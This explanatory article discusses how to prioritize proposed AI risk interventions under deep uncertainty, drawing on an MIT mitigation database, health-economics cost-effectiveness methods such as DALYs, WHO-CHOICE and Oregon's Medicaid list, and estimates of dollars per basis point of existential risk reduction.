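# Prioritizing among hundreds of proposed AI risk interventions under deep uncertainty

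## What is being ranked, and why is the uncertainty called deep?

Prioritizing AI risk interventions means deciding which proposals for reducing harm from artificial intelligence should get money, staff and political attention first. An intervention is any action meant to lower the probability or severity of such harm, for example a research programme, a company practice, a law or a training scheme. The harms range from familiar ones, such as discrimination by automated systems, to human extinction. There are hundreds of proposals, and nobody can pursue all of them at once.

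*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collects proposed mitigations from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025, including US and UK government guidance, a draft European code of practice and a California bill. Its 831 entries are in a public AI Risk Mitigation Database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and all but 16 are sorted into four categories and 23 subcategories.

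| Category | Entries | Largest subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | testing and auditing (127), data governance (57), post-deployment monitoring (50) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | risk management (125), board structure and oversight (35), safety decision frameworks (31) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | risk disclosure (44), system documentation (37), incident reporting (30) |
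| Technical and security | 101 | model safety engineering (38), model and infrastructure security (32), content safety controls (22) |
| Unclassified | 16 | |

For the other collection, *The 2025 Peregrine Report*, MxS interviewed 48 experts at AI companies, government AI safety institutes, the EU AI Office and research organisations such as RAND. It asked them which interventions would make a substantial difference over the next two years, given unlimited money and talent. Their answers produced 208 project proposals in eight domains, including technical alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their developers intend), international coordination and crisis preparedness. The project began as preparation for a retreat, where senior participants stress-tested and prioritized proposals. MxS then gave the report to several philanthropic funders as a planning resource. It is a good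 source of ideas for them, but the question assumed unlimited money, and funders have to choose within a budget.

### Entries and options

The entries differ in kind, which is one reason not to treat 831 or 208 as a number of options. The database's public page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, gives examples that include multi-factor authentication, ethics boards, carbon footprint assessments and techniques for making a trained model unlearn hazardous knowledge. A company can switch on multi-factor authentication by itself, but only a government can found a national AI governance institute, which is one of the 16 entries that fitted no category. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes something larger still, a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities.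 The treaty would count as a single entry on a list, even though states would have to negotiate, sign and enforce it.

The number of entries also depends on how finely each document divides its advice. A profile by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology supplied 203 entries and a UK government paper 170, together 45 percent of the database. California's Senate Bill 1047 supplied ten, though a statute might well change more than dozens of recommended procedures. Even for a single document, there is no one correct count. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked experts about 27 measures in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), but Saeri's team extracted 28 from the same paper.

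Entries in the database also overlap. One unclassified entry, "apply lifecycle risk controls", combines auditing, staged release and red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), which all have their own places elsewhere in the database. "Company risk culture" and "safety-first culture" come from different documents but look like much the same idea. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their subcategories overlap too, since both risk management and giving outside researchers access to a model involve testing.

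They also warn that how often a mitigation appears does not show how important it is. Model alignment has nine entries, spread across five of the 13 documents, while data governance has 57. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an earlier post on the same database, highlights alignment because the documents mention it so rarely despite its "fundamental importance" for catastrophic risks. The 13 documents are mostly addressed to companies that build the most capable systems, and are less useful to regulators, purchasers or users. They are also a small sample, since MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that researchers had mapped over 1,000 AI governance documents by April 2026 and that the total was still growing rapidly. So 831 is higher than the number of separate options in the sample, but probably lower than the number that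 exist.

### Three tasks that look alike

Comparing interventions requires a few concepts from economics and decision theory. One is expected value, the average of an action's possible results, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a research programme has a one-in-ten chance of lowering the probability of a global catastrophe from 5 percent to 4.5 percent, and otherwise achieves nothing. That reduction is 50 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), so the programme's expected value is a tenth of that, or a 5 basis point reduction in risk.

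Marginal value is the good done by the next unit of money or labour, given what others are already doing. It can be low even for very important work. For example, if a field already employs everyone able to do its research, another million dollars may add very little.

With these concepts it is easier to separate three tasks that people often run together: ranking risks, ranking interventions and dividing a budget.

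*Ranking risks* means asking which dangers are most probable and most severe. For example, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds of a Delphi study, a survey in which participants see how the group answered and can revise their own answers. The ratings show where experts think the danger lies, but not what anyone can do about it, and some grave risks are hard to reduce. One comment in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes the concentration of power as "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", with dynamics that technical interventions alone can hardly reverse.

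*Ranking interventions* means comparing how much harm each action would prevent for what it costs, and the order can be the reverse of a ranking of the risks by size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large risk has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and a small one has a 1 percent chance. If spending $100 million on the large risk removes a hundredth of it, the chance of catastrophe falls by 0.1 percentage points. If spending the same sum on the small risk halves it, the chance falls by 0.5 percentage points, which makes the intervention on the small risk the better one.

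*Dividing a budget* requires marginal values, which a ranking of whole interventions does not show, because returns usually diminish. Suppose the first $50 million spent on the small risk removes 45 of the 50 basis points, and the first $50 million spent on the large risk removes 8 of the 10. A funder who spends $100 million on the better intervention removes 50 basis points, while one who splits the money evenly removes 53. The second $50 million removes only 5 basis points if it goes to the small risk, but 8 if it goes to the large one.

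Philanthropic funders face the budget problem most directly, and on a growing scale. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders whose expected giving for 2026 adds up to about $1.85 billion, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. More than half of that comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. Even so, the organisation expects to "keep saying no to many proposals, even good ones".

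Funders do not always keep to their planned divisions once they see actual applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that pools the judgements of part-time evaluators, had estimated $2–4 million for one of the three tracks in its 2026 main round. Manifund reports that this track ended up the largest, at $31.2 million out of $63.1 million.

AI companies divide engineers and computing power among safeguards, and between safeguards and products. Governments need a ranking of risks to decide which threats deserve attention, and then a ranking of interventions to choose among laws whose costs fall mostly on other people. They also have budgets to divide. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, runs the Alignment Project, a pooled research fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Individual researchers can split their working lives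 only a little, so the ranking of interventions matters more to them than the division of a budget, and the best choice depends heavily on what each researcher is good at.

### Deep uncertainty

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of long-term policy, uses the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the right model of the forces that will shape the future, the probabilities to put into that model, and the value of the possible outcomes. An insurer that prices fire cover knows roughly how houses burn, can take frequencies from decades of claims, and can state the loss in money. People who make decisions about advanced AI have none of these advantages.

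The debate about AI contains all three. People disagree about the model, meaning how a catastrophe would come about. An AI system might pursue goals its developers never intended, someone might use a system as a weapon, or a few companies or governments might gather too much power. An intervention that looks excellent on one of these accounts can look useless or harmful on another. For instance, a programme that restricts powerful AI systems to a handful of trusted developers might reduce misuse but also concentrate power.

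The most consequential dispute about probabilities concerns timelines, meaning the probabilities people assign to when AI of a given capability will arrive. In its post, Coefficient Giving writes that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society profoundly, could arrive within a few years, but describes such projections as uncertain. It has therefore assigned one team to plan for an arrival that soon, while its other teams hedge across a range of dates. The question in the Peregrine interviews, by contrast, specified a two-year window. A five-year scheme to train researchers would be unlikely to do well under that question, however useful it would be if advanced AI took fifteen years to arrive.

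Disagreements about the value of outcomes are harder to resolve because evidence cannot settle them. Two people may agree on every forecast and still differ on how much present-day discrimination or loss of privacy is as bad as one basis point of extinction risk.

Expected value is awkward to use under deep uncertainty because the calculation needs a single set of probabilities and a single scale of value. Parties with different probabilities or values will rank the interventions differently, and the calculation provides no basis for choosing whose ranking should guide spending.

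### What a simple ranking needs

Some health systems use league tables, lists of treatments ordered by cost-effectiveness (benefit per unit of cost) that a payer funds from the top until the budget runs out. A simple ranking like this needs a common unit of benefit, estimates of each option's effect and cost, and options whose values do not depend on one another. The MIT database supplies none of these. Saeri and colleagues, who built it, write that their taxonomy of interventions "does not evaluate their effectiveness, cost, or interaction effects". Each requirement is also hard to meet for AI risk.

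A common unit is hard to find because the interventions address harms as different as carbon emissions and extinction, and because four of the 13 documents do not link their measures to any particular risk.

The effects of interventions are hard to estimate because no AI catastrophe has yet occurred, so there are no data on how often a safeguard prevents one. The safeguards are also new. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, describes safeguards for the most capable models as being in a "nascent state".

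Costs are hard to state because money is often not the scarce resource. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and says its own staff time is the main limit on its work. A project with a small budget may therefore still use a lot of what is scarce if it occupies three of the few qualified researchers.

The interventions' values depend on one another. For example, an outside auditor can find out very little without access to the AI system, yet the MIT AI Risk Initiative's taxonomy puts third-party audits and third-party access in separate categories. The Initiative leaves for future research how the actions of different parties "reinforce, substitute, or undermine" each other.

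## How do health systems rank hundreds of treatments?

Health economists have worked for decades on all three requirements of a league table, so their methods are a natural place to look for ways to rank AI risk interventions.

### The unit and the ratio

Researchers studying poorer countries usually measure a treatment's benefit by the number of disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) it averts. A DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Each condition has a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (death). Blindness had a weight of 0.6 in the official figures of the 2000s. If later years count as much as earlier ones, ten years of blindness came to six DALYs, and a death ten years early came to ten.

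The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) measures health gained, using weights from 0 for death to 1 for full health. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1992) gives an example. A group of people live 71.6 years on average: 65.2 in good health, 4.5 with a disability that does not confine them to bed (weight 0.59) and 1.9 confined to bed (weight 0.34). Multiplying each period by its weight and adding the results gives 68.5 healthy years, so disability reduces the total by about three years. The weights come from asking people about their preferences. In the time trade-off method, for example, interviewers ask people how many years of life they would give up to be in better health.

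Dividing a treatment's cost by its benefit gives its average cost per DALY or QALY. This average is enough to compare treatments for different diseases, but alternative treatments for the same disease need another step, because a patient who takes one usually gains less from another. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a health ministry can treat a disease in three ways.

| Treatment | Cost | DALYs averted | Average cost per DALY | Extra cost per extra DALY |
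|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic drug | $2 million | 20,000 | $100 | $100 (against no treatment) |
| Newer drug | $5 million | 26,000 | $192 | $500 (against the basic drug) |
| Surgery | $6 million | 24,000 | $250 | none: dominated |

Surgery costs more than the newer drug and averts fewer DALYs, so economists call it dominated and the ministry can drop it. The newer drug costs $192 per DALY averted overall, but choosing it over the basic drug costs another $3 million and averts another 6,000 DALYs, or $500 for each additional DALY. The ministry should compare this $500, called the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, with other uses of the $3 million.

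In *Progressive Realisation of Universal Health Coverage in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, Bertram, Lauer and colleagues (2021) followed these steps for 479 interventions in Southeast Asia, as part of the World Health Organization's WHO-CHOICE programme. They compared every intervention with doing nothing and put the one with the lowest average cost per healthy life year first. Then they added the next best, using incremental ratios within a disease programme, and removed dominated options as they went. Sixty interventions remained. The first was a policy to reduce sodium in food, at $0.23 per healthy life year, and the last was a helmet law for cyclists, at an incremental $23,692. The whole package would cost $19.80 per person per year in the long run, provided the country already had the staff, buildings and supply chains.

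### The threshold

A league table suits a payer that divides a fixed budget all at once. A payer that judges treatments one at a time, as they come to market, instead uses a threshold, the most it will pay for a unit of health. In principle, the threshold should equal the cost per unit of health of the care that the new treatment displaces from the budget.

Cost-effectiveness thresholds are partly conventions. Horton, Gelband and colleagues (2017), in *Ranking 93 health interventions for low- and middle-income countries by cost-effectiveness*, describe WHO guidance that called a treatment "very cost effective" if averting a DALY cost less than the country's annual income per person. They cite research suggesting that health budgets cannot cover everything that meets this threshold. They used lower thresholds for their own table, $200 per DALY for low-income countries and $500 for lower-middle-income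 ones, and more than half of the 93 interventions cost less than $200 per DALY.

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) evaluates about 70 medicines a year and recommends 91 percent of them. In April 2026 its standard threshold rose from £20,000–30,000 to £25,000–35,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), following a government decision made partly to support the life sciences industry. NICE expected the higher threshold to allow three to five more approvals a year. For ultra-rare diseases the threshold is £100,000–300,000, because companies find it hard to develop medicines and gather evidence for so few patients.

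### Why ranking pays

Ranking treatments is worth the work because they differ so widely in cost-effectiveness. In the WHO-CHOICE figures for eastern sub-Saharan Africa, measles vaccination costs $11 per healthy life year gained, and intensive blood sugar control for diabetes costs $9,648. A million dollars buys about 91,000 healthy life years through the vaccine and about 104 through the diabetes treatment. Even rough estimates help when gaps are this large, since the vaccine would still be the better buy if its true cost were a hundred times higher. Bertram and colleagues also found good and poor buys in essentially every disease area, so a ministry could not have decided what to fund by ranking diseases by the harm they do.

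The largest effort of this kind is *Disease Control Priorities*, a series that the World Bank began three decades ago. More than 500 people worked on its third edition. They selected interventions that offered good value for money, were feasible in poorer countries and addressed a considerable burden of disease (Watkins, Qi and colleagues, 2020, *Resource requirements for essential universal health coverage*). The resulting model package has 218 interventions, including a highest-priority group of 115 for countries that cannot afford the rest. Delivering all 218 to 80 percent of the population would cost about $79 per person per year in low-income countries, and delivering only the highest-priority group would cost about half that.

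Even the smaller group is a starting point for a country's own deliberation. Ethiopia, for example, used cost-effectiveness as one criterion when it revised its national package in 2019, and *Generalised cost-effectiveness analysis of 159 health interventions* (Eregata, Hailu and colleagues, 2021) reports the ratios behind that revision. The first volume of the fourth edition, from 2025, focuses on how countries set their own priorities. Pakwanja Twea, one of its editors, writes in the University of Bergen's *Disease Control Priorities 4 (DCP-4) Volume 1 Released on 6 March 2025* that most national packages are unaffordable with the resources available.

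### Options that come only whole

Working down a table by ratio gives the best result only if the payer can buy part of an option, or if each option is small compared with the budget. Suppose a payer has $3 million and two options. Option A costs $1 million and averts 10,000 DALYs, or $100 per DALY. Option C costs $3 million and averts 24,000 DALYs, or $125 per DALY. A payer who follows the table funds A first, and the remaining $2 million is not enough for C. This averts 10,000 DALYs, while funding C alone would have averted 24,000.

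If C could be funded in part, the table would be right, because the payer could fund A and two thirds of C and avert 26,000 DALYs, more than C achieves alone. Many treatments can be funded in part. For example, a ministry can vaccinate two thirds of a country's children. Indivisible treatments also matter less when each one is small relative to the budget. A payer with $300 million, and no option costing more than $3 million, would leave at most about 1 percent of the budget unspent by following the ratios.

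When options are large and indivisible, the payer has to compare combinations of options that fit the budget. Many AI interventions are like this. A legislature cannot pass two thirds of a liability law, and a research centre may need a minimum number of staff before it produces anything. A funder who approves small grants in order of their cost-effectiveness ratios could spend the money needed for a better, larger project.

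### Oregon's first list

In 1989 Oregon's legislature created a Health Services Commission to rank the services in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. When money was short, the state wanted to drop the least important services and keep everyone insured. According to DiPrete and Coffman's *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, the commission listed thousands of pairs of a condition and a treatment. Most pairs had no adequate outcome studies, so hundreds of specialists estimated the treatments' effects. In a telephone survey, 1,001 Oregonians rated symptoms and limitations on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health). The commission then ranked the pairs using a formula that combined costs and benefits.

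All the commissioners, physicians or not, thought the ranking conflicted substantially with their judgement. Cheap and effective treatments for minor conditions, such as misaligned teeth from thumb-sucking, ranked above moderately expensive and moderately effective treatments for very serious ones. CancerNetwork's *Oregon implements plan using prioritized list medical services* reports that diaper rash ranked as a top health concern, and that the commission's chair called the list "disastrous".

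Ranking treatments by cost per QALY can produce an order that most people would reject, even when every number is right. Suppose a cream costs $10 and yields 0.005 QALYs, which is $2,000 per QALY, while an operation costs $30,000 and yields ten, which is $3,000 per QALY. The cream ranks higher, although one operation does as much good as 2,000 tubes. Someone who wants only to maximize QALYs would accept this, because $30,000 spent on cream yields 15 QALYs spread over 3,000 people. Most people would save the one patient. DiPrete and Coffman agree with them, and conclude that cost-utility analysis can show what it costs to remedy a condition but not how important it is to treat it.

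Bad data may explain more of the failure than they allow. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared the state's lists with cost-effectiveness estimates from published studies. The rank correlation was −0.08, essentially no relationship, for the 1990 list and +0.39 for the 1991 list, which the commissioners had reordered by judgement. So the 1990 list, which the formula produced, was a poor ranking even by cost-effectiveness. The commission had tried to calculate ratios for thousands of condition-treatment pairs, but its chair came to realize that most of the necessary data did not exist.

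The commission abandoned the formula and sorted treatments into 17 categories. It ranked the categories by importance, beginning with treatments that prevent death from an acute condition and lead to full recovery, and ordered the treatments within each category by effectiveness and cost. The commissioners then moved individual items by hand, which produced a revised list of 709 items. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the legislature had drawn the funding line at number 587, just above surgery for a slipped disc.

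The federal government then objected that the survey might be biased against people with disabilities, and required the commission to remove the survey's results. As a result, the ranking depended even more on the commissioners' judgement.

In 2006, the commission brought back a formula but used cost only to break ties. Each of nine categories of care has a weight, from 100 for maternity and newborn care down to 1 for inconsequential care. The commission adds up scores for a condition's effects, such as lost healthy years and suffering, then multiplies the sum by the category weight, the treatment's effectiveness and how often patients need it. Preventive services have a category weight of 95, so one with an effects score of 10, an effectiveness of 4 and a need of 1 gets 95 × 10 × 4 × 1, or 3,800. A treatment with the same scores for a condition that clears up by itself gets 200, because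 its category weight is 5. The category weights, which are judgements about importance rather than measurements, therefore determine much of the ranking.

The list lasted three decades but saved little money. DiPrete and Coffman report that covering only the funded part of the list cost about 90 percent as much as covering all of it, because much of the expensive care ranks high. They also report that the federal government was reluctant to let the state cut benefits when revenue fell. Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project* states that the funding line has not moved since 2012. Oregon is the only state with such a list, and federal officials have told the state to phase out the legal authority for it by January 1, 2027.

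### A hundredfold error

The second edition of *Disease Control Priorities* estimated that treating soil-transmitted worms cost $3.41 per DALY, making deworming the second most cost-effective intervention in the book. Articles, advocacy groups and charity evaluators repeated the figure. GiveWell, one of those evaluators, corresponded with six scholars for months in 2011 before obtaining the spreadsheet behind it. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* reports five errors. Correcting all five raised the estimate to $326.43 per DALY, about 96 times the original figure.

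Almost the entire benefit in the spreadsheet came from a single symptom of roundworm infection, lasting cognitive impairment. Three mistakes had inflated it:

- The source table implied that 45,060 of every million children aged 5 to 14 in Latin America were at risk. The spreadsheet applied that number to only 208,530 children, an exaggeration of about five times.
- It counted everyone at risk as ill, when only about 5 percent were. That added a factor of 20.
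- The disability weight was 0.463, close to that for blindness, because the official tables had swapped it with the weight for blocked intestines. The right figure was 0.024, about 19 times smaller.

Correcting these three errors brought the estimate to $515. The other two errors were smaller and concerned whipworm. Correcting them after the first three made deworming look better again.

A simple check of the total would have revealed the problem. If 22 percent of the region's 110 million children of that age had a disability with a weight of 0.463, roundworm would have caused about 11.2 million DALYs a year among them. The official worldwide figure for roundworm was 915,000. The chapter contained this error even though it had 18 authors, including many of the leading experts, and the project's partners included the World Bank and the WHO.

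GiveWell thought the corrected figure understated deworming's cost-effectiveness, partly because it left out long-term effects, and put its own best estimate at $30–80 per DALY. It still considered deworming a promising intervention.

Nick Beckstead and GiveWell disagreed about how far to distrust the other estimates. Commenting on GiveWell's post, Beckstead thought there was a 70 percent chance that simple mistakes had not thrown off another highly rated estimate in the book by a factor of ten, and a 90 percent chance that they had not thrown it off by a factor of 100. Beckstead considered that good enough to use. GiveWell replied that 69 percent of all the book's estimates lay within a factor of ten of their average, and more than 97 percent within a factor of 100. Errors as common as Beckstead allowed could therefore produce the entire spread, even if every intervention were equally good.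 That extreme case is unlikely, since WHO-CHOICE later found an enormous spread using a single method throughout. But a table can put options in the wrong order whenever typical errors are as large as the gaps between them. An option at the very top may be there because of an error, and this problem grows with the number of rough estimates.

After the discovery, GiveWell became much more hesitant to rely on figures from the book that it could not check. It published its corrected spreadsheets and asked readers to look for mistakes. GiveWell (2013) later published a post by an outsider who had worked through the spreadsheets behind its estimates and found a couple more errors, none as dramatic. The third edition of *Disease Control Priorities* was peer reviewed under the US National Academies, and Watkins and colleagues put all the data and assumptions of their cost model online. Both practices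 address GiveWell's main complaint, whether or not the deworming case prompted them.

### Ranking research by its promise

Cost per DALY is hard to apply to medical research, because nobody knows what a study will find or whether anyone will use the result. AI safety research has the same difficulty. For such cases, health researchers often use the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) method, which a panel of 15 experts developed between 2005 and 2007 with World Bank funding. By 2026 it had more than 200 published applications.

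The organizers first define the context. According to *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, a review of the first 50 applications, this includes the health problem, the population that should benefit, how soon results should come, and whether the investor prefers safe or risky research. The organizers then choose a few criteria. As described in *Ideometrics* (2025), these can include whether research could answer the question, whether it would lead to an effective, affordable and deliverable treatment, how much disease the treatment could remove, and whether the benefits would be shared fairly. Dozens of experts propose ideas, the organizers merge duplicates, and the experts score every idea on every criterion.

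An idea's score on each criterion is the average of the answers received. Stakeholders such as patients or officials can weight the criteria, and the overall score is the weighted mean. Suppose one idea scores 0.9 for answerability, 0.8 for deliverability and 0.4 for reducing disease, while a more ambitious one scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights, the first idea ranks higher, at 0.70 to 0.67. If the stakeholders give disease reduction double weight, the ambitious idea scores higher, at 0.73 to 0.63. The ranking can therefore depend on which stakeholders set the weights.

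*Setting Priorities in Child Health Research Investments for South Africa* (2007) credits the method with being transparent and preventing a few people from dominating. It also notes that the experts and stakeholders may not be representative, and that researchers had not yet shown that following the resulting priorities reduces disease. The scores record what *Improving equity in respiratory disease outcomes in Africa using data-driven tools* (2026) calls the scorers' "collective optimism", and experts can all be optimistic about an idea that turns out to be wrong.

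A weighted mean lets a high score on one criterion make up for a very low one on another, although research needs to succeed at every stage to do any good. An idea that scores 0.1, 1 and 1 has a mean of 0.7, while one that scores 0.6 on all three criteria has a mean of 0.6. If the scores were the chances of passing three successive stages, the first idea would succeed 10 percent of the time and the second about 22 percent. The usual criteria also leave out the cost of the research itself, so the ranking reflects promise rather than value for money. Value-of-information analysis, which values research by how much it would improve a later decision, can include that cost but needs explicit probabilities.

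### What cost-effectiveness ranking takes for granted

Cost-effectiveness tables depend on measurements of what each option does. Horton and colleagues had 149 studies for their 93 interventions, but found the evidence skewed towards some interventions. Infectious diseases had many studies because international donors had prioritised them. Drugs and vaccines had more studies than attempts to change behaviour, because manufacturers use such studies to get their products adopted. A ranking of AI interventions could be skewed in the same way towards safeguards that companies can easily test. In Oregon, where measurements were missing altogether, a formula produced a ranking that nobody would defend.

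The tables also rely on treatments being used many times. A vaccine goes to millions of children, so its average effect is close to what a ministry will get, and later studies can correct a bad estimate. School nutrition programmes ranked high in the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities* but not in the table by Horton and colleagues, because newer estimates of their long-term effects were more cautious. Vaccines against rotavirus and pneumococcus moved up the ranking after their prices fell. Governments will negotiate a treaty on advanced AI once or a few times, so nobody will be able to observe its average effect and revise its place in a table.

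Finally, the options must be separable, meaning that the costs and benefits of one do not depend on which others are chosen. Bertram and colleagues add up costs and benefits across disease programmes, and with a few exceptions, such as heart disease and diabetes, their models do not account for people who have several illnesses. They acknowledge that this may overstate the benefits, and may also overstate the costs where clinics could deliver treatments together. Assuming separability is tolerable when one programme vaccinates children and another treats cancer, but much harder to defend for safeguards on the same AI system, which act on the same danger and so resemble rival drugs for one disease.

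## Can a price be put on a unit of AI risk reduction?

Health economists can compare a vaccine with a cancer drug because both avert disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). For AI catastrophes, the closest thing to a common unit is a one-basis-point (0.01 percentage point) reduction in the probability of catastrophe. Several people have tried to estimate what that reduction costs. Their figures range from under $2 million to over $70 billion, partly because they were answering different questions and partly because the most important input is a guess.

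### Ways to arrive at a price

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (Sempere, 2026) reviews ten methods a funder could use to judge work to reduce existential risk, which Sempere treats for simplicity as the risk of human extinction. The charity evaluator SoGive commissioned the review a few years before Sempere posted it in July 2026, so some of its inputs are old.

The most reliable methods are impossible here, since a randomized trial would need many copies of the world, some with the intervention and some without. Even such a trial could count one success twice. If a law passes only because two organisations both campaign for it, removing either one would stop it from passing, so each seems to deserve all the credit. Economists divide such credit with Shapley values, which average what a participant adds over every order in which the participants could have joined.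 This gives each organisation half. Calculating these values properly would take even more copies of the world, so Sempere suggests roughly correcting an estimate by scaling it down as the number of necessary participants goes up. Fellowships allow something closer to an experiment, because a funder can compare applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed.

In practice, grantmakers mostly rely on intuition, checklists or other funders' decisions. Sempere accepts some intuition but not checklists, because a project that scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as valuable. Copying other funders can leave a good project without money if each funder takes the others' refusal as a bad sign.

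Four methods lie between these extremes, and the most obvious is a direct estimate. In an invented example, a $5 million campaign has a 10 percent chance of winning an auditing law. If the law passes, regulators have a 30 percent chance of enforcing it well, which would lower the risk by 20 basis points. The expected reduction is 0.1 × 0.3 × 20, or 0.6 basis points, at about $8.3 million per basis point. The calculation is easy, but anyone who doubts the 20-basis-point estimate has reason to doubt the result.

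Relative comparisons avoid absolute numbers. An interviewer asks people how many times as valuable one project is as another, then places all the projects on one scale. Someone who rates A at ten times B and B at five times C, but A at only 20 times C, has an inconsistency to resolve, because the first two ratings imply that A is worth 50 times C. The scale is still based on intuition, and it can't be converted to dollars per basis point until someone puts a price on at least one of the projects.

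A funder can also count intermediate outputs, such as research papers or meetings with policymakers, adjust them for quality, and hope they correlate with risk reduction. Or the funder can set a threshold and ask only whether a project is clearly above or below it, which may be enough for a decision. Sempere recommends these last two methods most strongly.

### What safety research has cost

To set one funding threshold, Sempere used four inputs to estimate how much technical AI safety research has cost so far per basis point of risk reduction. A proposal that costs more per basis point is not worth funding, because a funder could always put more money into technical safety research instead, for instance through MATS, a mentoring programme for safety researchers.

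| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk removed by the AI safety community | 0.01% (1 basis point) | 2% (200 basis points) | 200 |
| People in the community | 300 | 10,000 | 33 |
| Cost per person per year | $70,000 | $150,000 | 2.1 |
| Average career so far, in years | 3 | 7 | 2.3 |

The price of reducing risk by one basis point is the number of people times the annual cost per person times the number of years, divided by the basis points removed. If every input takes the value that makes the price lowest, 300 people at $70,000 a year for 3 years cost $63 million and remove 200 basis points, which is $315,000 per basis point. The least favorable inputs give a price of $10.5 billion per basis point, about 33,000 times as much.

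Sempere's own range, from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, is far narrower because it combines probability distributions for the four inputs, which are rarely all extreme at once. If each input independently had a 5 percent chance of falling beyond the low-cost end of its range, the chance that all four would do so would be one in 160,000.

A calculator gives nearly the same answer if the inputs are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The natural logarithms of the four ratios in the table are 5.3, 3.5, 0.8 and 0.8. Because independent errors partly cancel, the correct procedure is to square these numbers, add the squares and take the square root. That gives 6.5, a factor of about 640, and a range of $2.3 million to $1.5 billion. Adding the logarithms directly gives 10.4, which is the earlier factor of 33,000.

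Measured by these squares, about two thirds of the spread comes from uncertainty about how much risk the community has removed, and most of the rest comes from uncertainty about how many people are in it. Pay and career length contribute 3 percent. If the number of people, pay and career length are each set to the middle of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, the community has cost about $813 million. The price is then $4 million per basis point if the community removed 200 basis points of risk, and $813 million if it removed one.

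Better payroll data would therefore hardly help, and there are no data on the input that matters, the size of the risk reduction. Sempere puts the reduction above 0.01 percent, reasoning that it is not completely insignificant, and picks 2 percent as a reasonable upper bound. SoGive's editors suspected that the true figure could be higher.

The price also depends on which average is used. Sempere's median price is $26.7 million per basis point, but the mean is $93.8 billion, because in some simulated cases the community achieved almost nothing and the price per basis point was enormous. Suppose $10 million is equally likely to buy ten basis points or a tenth of one. The price is then either $1 million or $100 million per basis point, which averages $50.5 million. But the $10 million buys 5.05 basis points in expectation, at about $2 million each. A funder who cares about expected value should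 therefore average risk reduction per dollar rather than dollars per unit of risk reduction. Sempere's mean is 0.136 basis points per million dollars, equivalent to about $7.4 million per basis point, less than a third of the median price.

### Three meanings of a price

Sempere thinks people have confused three questions about price, and have overvalued some projects as a result. The first is what preventing the catastrophe would be worth if each life counts for as much as people value their own. The second is at what price a donor should prefer reducing existential risk to global health work. The third is how cheaply anyone can buy a basis point of risk reduction today. Most published figures apply to only one of these questions.

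| Dollars per basis point | Origin | Question |
|---|---|---|
| $1.8 million–$1.25 billion | Sempere, safety research | What has a basis point cost so far? |
| $5.4 million | Sempere, low threshold | What would it cost if the money now available removed all existential risk? |
| About $3 billion | Sempere, high threshold | What would it cost in the largest effort humanity could mount? |
| $100 million–$1 billion | Linch, a forum user | What price seems right, given the grants on offer? |
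| $3.5 billion | Khorton, a forum user | What is it worth, at the price of saving lives today? |
| $20 billion | Open Philanthropy | At what price does it beat global development work? |
| $133–333 million | Rethink Priorities, 2023 | What might a hypothetical giant AI project achieve? |

Khorton's figure is easy to reconstruct. One basis point of eight billion people is 800,000 expected lives. Dividing $3.5 billion by 800,000 gives about $4,400 per life, close to what the best global health charities spend to save one. Sempere had once used the same kind of reasoning to arrive at more than $70 billion.

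A donor choosing among AI interventions needs to know the lowest price at which risk reduction is available. Sempere gives the personal example of headphones that were worth at least $6,000 in productivity and mental health but cost less than $500. Similarly, a funder might value a basis point of risk reduction at $20 billion but refuse to pay $1 billion for it if other projects offer the same reduction for $30 million.

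The last row of the table corrects a conversion error. Sempere reports that, under the default settings in a model by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, a project costing $8–20 billion reduces existential risk by 0.6 percent, and converts this to $1.6–4 million per basis point. But 0.6 percent is 60 basis points, so the correct price is $133–333 million per basis point, about 83 times higher. The mistake would change a funder's decision, because $1.6–4 million is below Sempere's low threshold, the level at which a funder should "fund enthusiastically", while the correct price is five to twelve times the median for ordinary safety research.

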